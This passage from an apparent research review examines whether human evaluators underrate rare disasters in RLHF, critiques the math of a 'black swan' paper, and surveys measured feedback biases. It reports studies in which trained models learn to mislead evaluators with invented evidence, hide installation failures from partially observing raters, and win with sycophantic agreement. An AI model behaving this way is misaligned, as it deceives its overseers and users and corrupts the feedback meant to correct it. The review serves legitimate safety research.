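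The bound is positive only if (R_max − R_bs) × ε_min is greater than R_bs × ε_bs. Since ε_min can't exceed ε_bs, R_bs must be less than half of R_max. So people must substantially underrate the harm over more than half of the possible range of losses. With the probabilities in the example, the requirement is stricter, and R_bs must be below 333. Lee and colleagues write that the bound holds "under specific conditions" on these quantities but never list the conditions.

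The formula also behaves differently from their description of it. They treat ε_bs as a measure of how far w is distorted, so a larger ε_bs should mean a larger gap, but ε_bs appears with a minus sign. Doubling it to 0.02 in the first case reduces the bound from 0.16 to zero. They also say that the bound converges to zero as people's perception becomes safe. But R_bs rises towards R_max as that happens, and the bound becomes negative well before R_bs reaches R_max.

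The proof has a more serious gap, because errors about severity and errors about likelihood can offset each other. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 50% chance of losing 10. Its true value is −1 − 5 = −6. Suppose someone gives the disaster no weight, but weights the smaller loss at 60% and perceives its size accurately. The perceived value is then 0.6 × (−10) = −6. Lee and colleagues' curve for losses allows these weights, since it underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones. If this person also greatly underestimates how bad the disaster is, the disaster is an S-black swan, yet the policy's perceived value still equals its true value.

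To reach a positive bound, Lee and colleagues split the gap into a part due to u and a part due to w, and subtract the second from the first. They state that the second part is at most C times the final expression, where C is between 0 and 1. If C is 1, the subtraction leaves zero, and their steps don't show that C must be less than 1. The proof also replaces the policy's true value with its value under a "safe" perception. Since safe perception need not be accurate, even a valid version of this bound wouldn't measure the distance from the true value.

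A gap in value doesn't always lead to a bad choice, either. Someone who feels every loss as half its true size gives every policy the wrong value but still ranks the policies correctly. The bound compares two valuations of a single policy, although Lee and colleagues present it as a measure of how far people must deviate from the best real-world policy. To show harm, one also has to show that the error favours the worse option, as it does with the machine.

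The valid part can be stated more simply. If people ignore an event that has probability p and loss L under a policy, but value everything else correctly, they overvalue the policy by pL. For example, ignoring a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 produces an error of 5, and collecting more observations that leave out the event will not reduce it.

### Are the worst events also the rarest?

Definition 4 ranks events by probability, whereas cumulative prospect theory ranks losses from the worst upwards. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues combine the two rankings in a formula for the perceived value of a policy:

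Σ u(R_i) × [w(P_1 + … + P_i) − w(P_1 + … + P_(i−1))]

Here R_i is the i-th worst reward and P_i is the i-th smallest probability. The formula sorts the two lists separately, so it pairs the worst reward with the smallest probability, the second-worst with the second-smallest, and so on. The formula is correct only if the worst event is the rarest.

The formula should give the true value for a person who perceives everything accurately. Suppose that a machine has a 2% chance of a serious failure (value −1,000), a 1% chance of a minor fault (value −15), and a 97% chance of running normally (value 0). Its true value is −20 − 0.15 = −20.15. The formula pairs the serious failure with the 1% and the minor fault with the 2%, giving −10 − 0.3 = −10.3, which understates the expected loss by about half.

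The proof of Theorem 4 avoids this error by ranking rewards from worst to best, as in the continuous definition. But it applies w to the probability of doing better than a given loss, whereas prospect theory applies w to the probability of doing worse. The two versions agree if perception is accurate, but they can differ for the curves that matter here. Those curves are flat near zero but need not be flat near one, so the proof's version can give some weight to a disaster that should get none.

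### Theorem 5: how long until a black swan occurs?

Theorem 5 is about the number of steps after which an agent will have met an S-black swan with probability at least δ. As printed, t steps are enough if

t ≥ ln(δ / p_min) / ln(1 − p_max) + 1

where p_min and p_max are lower and upper limits on the chance of meeting one at any step. Suppose that both are 0.001 and that δ is 0.95. The right-hand side is then about −6,852. Every positive number of steps exceeds that, so the theorem implies that a single step brings a 95% chance of an event whose probability is 0.1%.

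Two errors produce this result. In the last line of the proof, Lee and colleagues divide an inequality by ln(1 − p_max), which is negative, without reversing its direction. The proof also starts from the wrong probability, so correcting the direction wouldn't be enough to fix the theorem. It uses the chance that the first black swan occurs at exactly step t instead of the chance that one occurs by step t.

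The correct formula is short if each step independently has probability p of producing the event. The chance of avoiding it for t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Setting this to at least δ gives

t ≥ ln(1 − δ) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.95, the waiting time is 2,995 steps. The result is positive because both logarithms are negative.

Independence is a strong assumption for an MDP. Suppose an event takes up 0.1% of steps in the long run but arrives in spells averaging 100 steps. New spells then begin about once every 100,000 steps, so an agent that starts outside one needs about 300,000 steps for a 95% chance of meeting the event.

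Lee and colleagues also assume that the agent follows the optimal policy and that this policy can move from any state to any other in a single step. For the machine, the optimal policy is to check, and an operator who checks never sees a failure. Only an operator who skips the check is in danger, with a 95% chance of at least one failure within 149 unchecked runs.

Lee and colleagues say the theorem indicates how often people should correct their perceptions, with larger perception gaps and more frequent black swans requiring more frequent correction. A waiting time isn't enough to establish this, because it only gives the point by which an event has probably happened. People also have to notice the event and revise their beliefs, and the theorem models neither.

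### The antifragility paper

Jin and Lee restate the first four theorems to argue for "antifragile" AI safety, safety that improves through exposure to shocks. They define a black swan by its effect on decisions. Their robustness gap is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that looks best, and a black swan occurs when this gap is large. This definition addresses one weakness of Theorem 4, because the gap is zero for anyone who misjudges every policy but still chooses the best one.

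Most of the other limits remain, and some get worse. Jin and Lee combine Theorems 1 and 2 to claim that no black swan can occur if there is one step or only two states, but they omit the condition that earlier rewards are zero. The machine has two states and a robustness gap of 5. Multiplying every amount by 1,000 raises the gap to 5,000, so the gap in a two-state problem can be arbitrarily large.

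Jin and Lee's version of Theorem 3 is also stronger than the original. Lee and colleagues claimed that, for a distorted w, some environment exists in which the best policy changes. Jin and Lee claim that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a misperception that makes a catastrophic policy look best. Their claim is false for an environment where every action has the same consequences, since no policy there is worse than another.

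A footnote shortens the lower bound of Theorem 4 to a constant multiple of ε_min × C_bs, leaving out the subtracted term. The shortened bound is 0.5 in both cases worked through above, while the original formula gives 0.16 and −0.16. The shortened bound is always positive only because it omits the term that can make the original negative.

Jin and Lee do add one useful result that is correct. It uses three quantities: c, the error in the perceived value of the chosen policy; δ, the amount by which that policy seems better than the truly best one; and ε, the error in the perceived value of the truly best policy. If c is greater than δ + ε, then

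robustness gap ≥ c − (δ + ε)

The operator values skipping at −5 when its true value is −20, so c is 15. Skipping seems better than checking by 10, so δ is 10. The operator's value for checking is correct, so ε is zero. The result gives a gap of at least 15 − 10 = 5, which equals the true loss from skipping instead of checking. This result works where the bound in Theorem 4 fails because it accounts for how the error affects the comparison between policies.

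Jin and Lee's results don't establish their claim that black swans are inevitable in any sufficiently complex environment. Their corollary applies when the three quantities have the right sizes, and their version of Theorem 3 concerns misperceptions that one could construct. Neither shows that anyone holds such a misperception. They have better support for their claim that fine-tuning on data collected within a distorted model won't help while that model still treats the dangerous states as impossible. This is the valid part of Theorem 4, and it depends on people really discounting rare disasters to that degree.

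## Do people underrate rare disasters?

People usually give a rare loss too much weight when someone tells them the odds, but most give it too little when they have to learn the odds from a handful of cases, often because the loss never occurs in those cases. The black-swan hypothesis requires that people give rare losses too little weight, so its relevance to AI training depends on how evaluators learn about risks.

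### When people know the odds

In the insurance problem, prospect theory predicts that a household that knows the odds will give its 1% risk a weight of about 4% and buy the policy. It would decline only if the weight fell below about 2.5%.

The curves that Lee and colleagues define predict the opposite choice. Under their Definition 2, the 1% risk gets a weight below 1%. Their value curve also makes each extra unit of loss count for no more than the one before, so a loss of 1,000 can feel at most 67 times as bad as a loss of 15. Going uninsured therefore feels at most 0.67 times as bad as paying the premium. Anyone who fits both definitions declines the insurance, whatever the exact shape of the curves, as long as a 1% risk counts as rare.

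Lee and colleagues present Definition 2 as a summary of prospect theory's findings, but it matches the theory only for gains. Under the definition, people underweight small probabilities of losses, while in prospect theory they overweight small probabilities of losses as well as gains. The theory uses this overweighting to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

On the 1992 curves, people's insensitivity to the scale of harm doesn't make them underrate rare disasters. A loss ten times as large feels only 7.6 times as bad, but when the probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, its weight falls only to about a fifth, so the larger, rarer loss counts for more overall. The highest premium that a household would accept for a loss L with probability p is L × w(p)^(1/0.88), where w(p) is the weight given to that probability. In each row below, the average loss is 10.

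| Loss | Probability | Highest acceptable premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 44 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 120 |

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the gambles that Tversky and Kahneman studied, so their exact premiums are unreliable. But the theory does predict that people who know the odds will worry more about a disaster as it becomes rarer and larger, if the average loss stays the same.

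### When people learn from cases

Most risks come without stated odds. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, but a doctor who has vaccinated 500 children has a 96% chance of never having seen one. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this vaccine to explain why doctors and parents might disagree, then tests whether the source of people's information changes their choices.

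They gave gambling problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from one of the gambles. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Four of the six problems offered a gamble against a certain amount:

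| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |

The gamble in the first row is the most like a rare disaster. It is slightly worse on average than the alternative, and twice as many students took it after sampling as after reading the odds. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the less likely outcome mattered less than it did to those who read the odds. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and it averaged 36 percentage points across all six problems.

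The students who sampled made a median of only 15 draws, split between the two buttons. In the problem with the rare loss of 32, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 took the gamble. Later draws also predicted choices better than earlier ones. The later half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half, and a rare event is less likely than a common one to be among the most recent draws.

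These results support the hypothesis better than prospect theory does, but the events were neither very rare nor very harmful. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and the largest loss was 64 cents.

### Sampling error or underweighting?

If an event happens in 1% of cases and many people each see 20 cases, about 82% of them will never see the event. Those who take what they saw at face value will estimate its probability at zero. The other 18% will see it at least once and, by the same reasoning, estimate its probability at 5% or more. The average estimate will be 1%, even though most people's estimates are too low. This is sampling error, and it would affect even a careful observer who relied only on those 20 cases. Underweighting is a different problem, a psychological bias in which someone who has seen an event in 1% of cases acts as if it were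 rarer than that.

Researchers disagree about how much sampling error and underweighting each contribute to the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that sampling error explains the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

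*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The description-experience gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices of the option favoured by underweighting rare events, and 13.4 points when they counted choices predicted by the 1992 version of prospect theory. Both figures are far below the 36 points found in the original experiment.

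Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. People made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of the problems at least one possible outcome, typically the rare one, never came up. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases where people had seen outcomes about as often as the true odds implied, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

Experiments designed to remove sampling error gave mixed results. Ungemach and colleagues had people draw a large, fixed number of outcomes without replacement, so that everyone saw the true frequencies. They still found gaps of 19 and 23 points. Rakow and colleagues instead described to one group the exact samples that another group had drawn, and found a gap of only 5 points. Wulff and colleagues warn that this second method can shrink the gap artificially. If a student never draws the 32, the matching description is a choice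 between nothing and a certain 3, and everyone picks the 3.

Attempts to estimate the weighting curve directly are also inconclusive. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people underweight rare events they have learned about from experience, and 14 found that people overweight them. The remaining gap could mean that people underweight rare events after learning about them from experience, or only that they overweight them less than when they are told the odds.

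The evidence for sampling error is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a distorted weighting curve. This is only a limited problem for the black-swan hypothesis, because Lee and colleagues define irrationality as rational behaviour based on a false belief. People who have seen a misleading sample fit that description well, since they mostly choose sensibly on incomplete evidence. When their sample left out a possible outcome, a median of 89% of their choices went to the option with the better average in the draws they had seen.

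People can also give an unseen event no weight at all, as the rarity condition for an S-black swan requires, and then its size has no influence either. A person who has seen 20 safe cases has the same record whether the missing event would cause a loss of 32 or 32 million. People are then even less sensitive to scale than the value curve implies, and the extra weight they give to small stated odds can't compensate for this.

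### How sampling error can become a shared error

Sampling error can be a problem for RLHF even when it differs from one evaluator to the next, because the errors don't average out if each evaluator reports only a preference.

Suppose each evaluator has watched 20 unchecked runs of the machine that fails in 2% of such runs, where each failure costs 1,000 and a check costs the operator 15. About 67% of evaluators have seen no failure and prefer to skip the check. The rest have seen at least one, estimate the risk at 5% or more, and prefer to check. Their estimates average to the correct 2%, which favours checking. But because evaluators prefer skipping by two to one, a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would give skipping a reward about 0.7 higher than checking.

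Adding evaluators with the same amount of experience won't change this, but giving each evaluator more experience would. If each had watched 200 runs, only about 24% would have seen too few failures to justify the check. But for a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, 200 runs would almost never be enough. In these conditions, sampling error acts as a perception gap, even though no evaluator has a psychological bias.

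The size of the gap also depends on what people are comparing. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain, and about 7.5 points when both were risky. They suggest that people may misjudge the rare events in both risky options, so that the errors partly cancel. Something similar could happen when two answers carry comparable hidden risks. In the earlier medical example, however, only one answer includes a warning about the dangerous drug interaction, so the comparison is closer to a choice between a risky and a safe option, where the gap is larger.

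### Unseen hazards and publicised ones

Lee and colleagues describe people both underestimating and overestimating rare dangers outside the laboratory. Citing research on occupational safety, they say people in dangerous jobs may underestimate the chance of an accident if they have never seen one. They also say news coverage can lead people to overestimate the risk of a plane crash, because the public hears about every crash but not every safe flight.

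Both errors can come from an unrepresentative sample. A worker's own experience usually contains too few accidents, while the news contains far too many crashes. Whether people underrate or overrate an event therefore depends on how they hear about it as well as on how rare it is. This is a problem for Definition 2, which applies the same distortion to all losses with the same place in the ranking. A single curve can't describe someone who ignores a 1-in-100,000 accident at work but worries about an equally likely crash.

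Lee and colleagues also suggest, following Opaluch and Segerson, that rare events are hard to judge because they provide too little data. That explains why people's estimates are unreliable but not why they would be too low, since someone with little data could just as easily overestimate the risk.

Skill at forecasting may not help much with rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers discuss tournaments in which "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy, outperformed rival teams at predicting world events. The organisers chose questions about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly. When the paper was written, nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks, and new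 studies were about to begin.

People learn little about rare events from feedback because they can make hundreds of forecasts without seeing one happen. The tournaments had just over 400 questions in four years. If each had been about an independent event with a 0.1% probability, there would have been a 67% chance that none of the events happened. In that case, a forecaster who called them all impossible would have had a perfect score.

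The Brier score, the usual scoring rule, doesn't help much either. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Calling a 0.1% event impossible, rather than giving the right probability, worsens a forecaster's score on average by only (0.001)², or one millionth of a point. Calling a 50% event 40% likely worsens it by 0.01, which is ten thousand times as much. Tetlock and colleagues mention logarithmic scoring as an alternative for extreme risks, because it severely penalizes forecasters who dismiss an event that then happens.

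### What evaluators see

Evaluators mostly judge samples of a system's behaviour without being told how often it causes harm. They are therefore more like the students who clicked buttons than the students who read the odds, which makes them more likely to underrate rare harms. This applies especially to systems that browse the web or run code. An evaluator who has watched hundreds of sessions end well has good reason to trust the system, but little information about a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions.

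The comparison is weaker for chatbots. The students saw an outcome after each click, but an evaluator who reads a medical answer usually doesn't learn what happened to a patient who followed it. The evaluator's judgement therefore depends on what they already know. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous drug interaction, while someone who has never heard of it will give it no weight. An evaluator who has just read a news story about a similar death may give it too much weight.

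Written guidelines can also draw attention to particular hazards. In an experiment reviewed by Wulff and colleagues, Abdellaoui and colleagues let people sample outcomes, then showed them a complete list of the possible ones. These people overweighted rare events, although less than people who knew the odds. A hazard named in the guidelines may therefore get more weight than one evaluators have to think of themselves.

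But that extra attention may not last. People who choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to start with the certain loss, then come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. Evaluators who begin by looking carefully for a named hazard could likewise relax after a long run of harmless answers.

None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI systems. The students in the button experiment gambled with their own small payments, whereas evaluators judge risks that mostly fall on strangers. A direct test would ask two groups of evaluators to compare the same pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair carries a small, known chance of serious harm. One group would read the odds, and the other would read a few dozen past cases. If the description–experience gap applies to evaluators, the group that reads cases should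 choose the risky answer more often.

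## What systematic errors have been measured in human feedback?

People who evaluate AI systems tend to favour answers that agree with the user and sound confident, and they often approve wrong answers that look right. Researchers have measured these tendencies mostly in everyday tasks, such as answering questions, summarising articles and writing code. They have much less evidence about the rare, severe harm that the black-swan hypothesis concerns.

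### Noise and shared error

Evaluators' random mistakes average out over many judgements, but the mistakes they share end up in the learned reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, so careful evaluators would split evenly between them. The share choosing answer A is typically within 1.6 percentage points of 50% with 1,000 independent judgements, and within 0.16 points with 100,000.

Suppose something raises the chance of choosing A by 15 points in a fifth of the judgements. A's expected share of the choices then rises from 50% to 53%, however many judgements developers collect. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 then gives A a reward 0.12 higher than the other answer.

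These illustrative figures come from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress could cause such a shift, because evaluators under sustained strain might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They propose an audit to test this. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material, and not from people who compare AI answers. The most direct prediction is that evaluators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual evaluators could check it.

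Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show why a shared error can be hard to notice. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the data are about as informative as 48 independent judgements. The typical error in the overall share is then about 7 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point shift. Checking whether evaluators agree with one another doesn't help to detect a shared error, because the evaluators who make it will agree.

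### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human judgements encourage it, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same.

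Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

Preferring answers that agree with the user isn't an error when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to label users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how far each answer endorsed them. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes between two models' answers on a public website) and Community Alignment (judgements from evaluators in five countries).

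| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

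Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which also found only slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers, across four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their own results weaken the simple story that people generally reward flattery. That seems fair for the averages, but the 23.4 points still need explaining. Chatbot Arena voters are users judging answers to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request. People may find it harder to reject agreement when the mistaken view is their own. The datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

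If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, evaluators will rightly favour answers that endorse them. A reward model trained on these judgements may then learn to give higher scores to answers that endorse any claim, valid or not.

### Confidence and length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences the single overall score that evaluators give an answer. One group of crowdworkers gave each of 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Misreporting information from the request and making factual errors lowered it much less.

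In a second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write more or less assertively. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

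Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this doesn't show whether evaluators reward a confident tone or better answers sound more confident. Ratings also rose with length until the answers became repetitive, but a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs.

These biases could work for or against safety. In the earlier medical example, fewer raters might choose answer B because the warning about a drug interaction makes it sound less confident, but the warning also makes the answer longer, which might offset some of that loss.

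### Wrong answers that look right

People sometimes prefer a persuasive false answer to a correct one. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, then showed crowdworkers two replies, one that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so the test measured whether they could recognise a falsehood, not whether they liked to hear their own views repeated. The test was demanding because each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

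In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF changes the errors people make when judging a model's outputs. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The students could also run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

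Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model through RLHF with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated evaluators by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. People did all the evaluations after training.

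| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. After task-specific training, evaluators' error rate was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

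Wrong arguments became more consistent after training, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs.

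The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the exact rates may not carry over to present systems, but the direction of the change matters more. Lee and colleagues describe misperception with fixed curves, but even if evaluators' weaknesses stay fixed, training can make the system produce more of the outputs they misjudge. An error rate measured before training can therefore underestimate how often evaluators misjudge the trained system.

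### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A system that runs code or browses the web may do much of its work out of the evaluator's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who infer what happened from what they can observe, then choose based on those beliefs, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Its example is an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them.

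Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. A failure with a hidden message is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. An evaluator who sees a log without errors thinks there is a 75% chance that the installation succeeded. The silent log therefore seems to be worth

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the silent log to the visible error 78% of the time. Someone who knew about the hidden message would prefer it only 27% of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model learns to score hiding the failure 1.25 points above reporting it, when it should be 1 point below. Hiding the failure gets a higher learned reward than reporting it whenever evaluators think a silent log means success more than a third of the time.

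Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to evaluators but is worse than the truly best policy must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the policy's results by more than they overestimate the best policy's. Overjustification means that the policy sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

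The proof concerns an idealised evaluator, so it doesn't show how often real evaluators make this mistake. But the mechanism is close to the rarity condition for S-black swans. If the evaluator in the example thought hidden failures were impossible, they would value the silent log at 1, however severe a hidden failure was.

### Limited attention

Evaluators can also miss things that are in plain view. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adapts the Bradley–Terry model so that attention varies from one comparison to the next:

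log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (r_A − r_B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. β measures how much attention the evaluator gives to the relevant difference in this comparison, and η measures how much the evaluator favours one answer for other reasons, such as a familiar format.

If η is zero, a true difference of 50 with β = 0.01 gives log-odds of 0.5, and the evaluator chooses the better answer 62% of the time. A true difference of 0.5 with β = 1 gives the same result. A near-even vote can therefore mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one is far worse in a way few people notice. Developers can collect more votes to establish which answer is better, but for weak signals they need about a hundred times as many if attention falls to a tenth, and no number is enough if attention falls to zero.

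Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most evaluators prefer the better option in each pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. 60% of evaluators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's flaw is obvious next to B. If evaluators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, with C set at zero. B ranks first because the model interprets stronger agreement as a larger difference in quality, even when evaluators agree because the comparison is easy.

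Xing looked for signs of limited attention in Chatbot Arena votes. If one set of rewards explained the votes, model A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C would equal A's advantage over C, measured in log-odds. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation didn't fit any set of rewards, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The effect weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Combining votes from people with different tastes, on different prompts, could also produce this pattern, so the result is consistent with limited attention but doesn't demonstrate it.

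A second dataset came from a visual perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold from person to person. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. It is not yet known whether the same is true when people compare AI answers.

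### Do AI judges make the same errors?

A reward model learns to predict human choices, so it is likely to learn some human errors too. Wen and colleagues provide good evidence of this. They trained a language model against a reward model that had learned only from Chatbot Arena votes, and this made a different group of people approve more wrong answers. The reward model had evidently picked up weaknesses that the two groups share.

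Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. For 95% of misconceptions, the model scored a convincing false reply above a correction with no explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

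Human evaluators may not be the only source of the reward model's errors. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, so the reward model may have failed on the hardest ones partly because it lacked the relevant knowledge. But it selected fewer false replies when they added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation, which suggests that it had some relevant knowledge it wasn't using.

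Instructions can push an AI judge in the other direction too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small language model on the judges' scores. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the criteria gave those values less weight. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random changed behaviour in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can reward misplaced agreement, but not how often they do.

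### Everyday quality and severe harm

Preferences for agreement, confidence and length are errors in judging everyday quality. The studies that measured them support one premise of the hypothesis, that shared human errors enter preference data, but they don't show that people underrate rare disasters. The same is true of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the wrong outputs were answers that misread a passage or programs that failed their tests.

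Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to measuring severity when they compared low-stakes and high-stakes claims, but their results differed between datasets. As the stakes rose, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. These gaps include valid claims, for which agreement is appropriate. "Stakes" also refers to how much the user's claim matters, not to the small chance of a disaster.

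Hosking and colleagues asked evaluators about harm, but fewer than 1% of the outputs were harmful, and harmfulness had no measurable influence on the overall scores. Evaluators may still care about harm, because the statistical method, Lasso regression, sets weak effects to zero, and a rare error has a weak measured effect even when each case matters a great deal. In the method's usual form, at the setting they used, an error found in 0.5% of outputs would have to lower the score by about 2 points out of 5 to receive any weight.

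Much rarer harms would probably not appear in a sample of 900. To measure how evaluators respond to them, researchers would have to plant dangerous answers and record which ones people approve.

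## Can the true reward be recovered from biased feedback?

A learner can't tell from comparisons alone whether evaluators prefer an answer because it is better or because they mistakenly think it is. To recover the true reward, it needs other information, such as the real results of some choices or a correct account of how people err. Researchers disagree about how accurate that account has to be. Even a perfect account isn't enough to recover the true reward for a disaster that people treat as impossible.

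### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Suppose an answer's true reward is R and evaluators perceive it as R + b, where b is a bias they share. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

β × [(R_A + b_A) − (R_B + b_B)]

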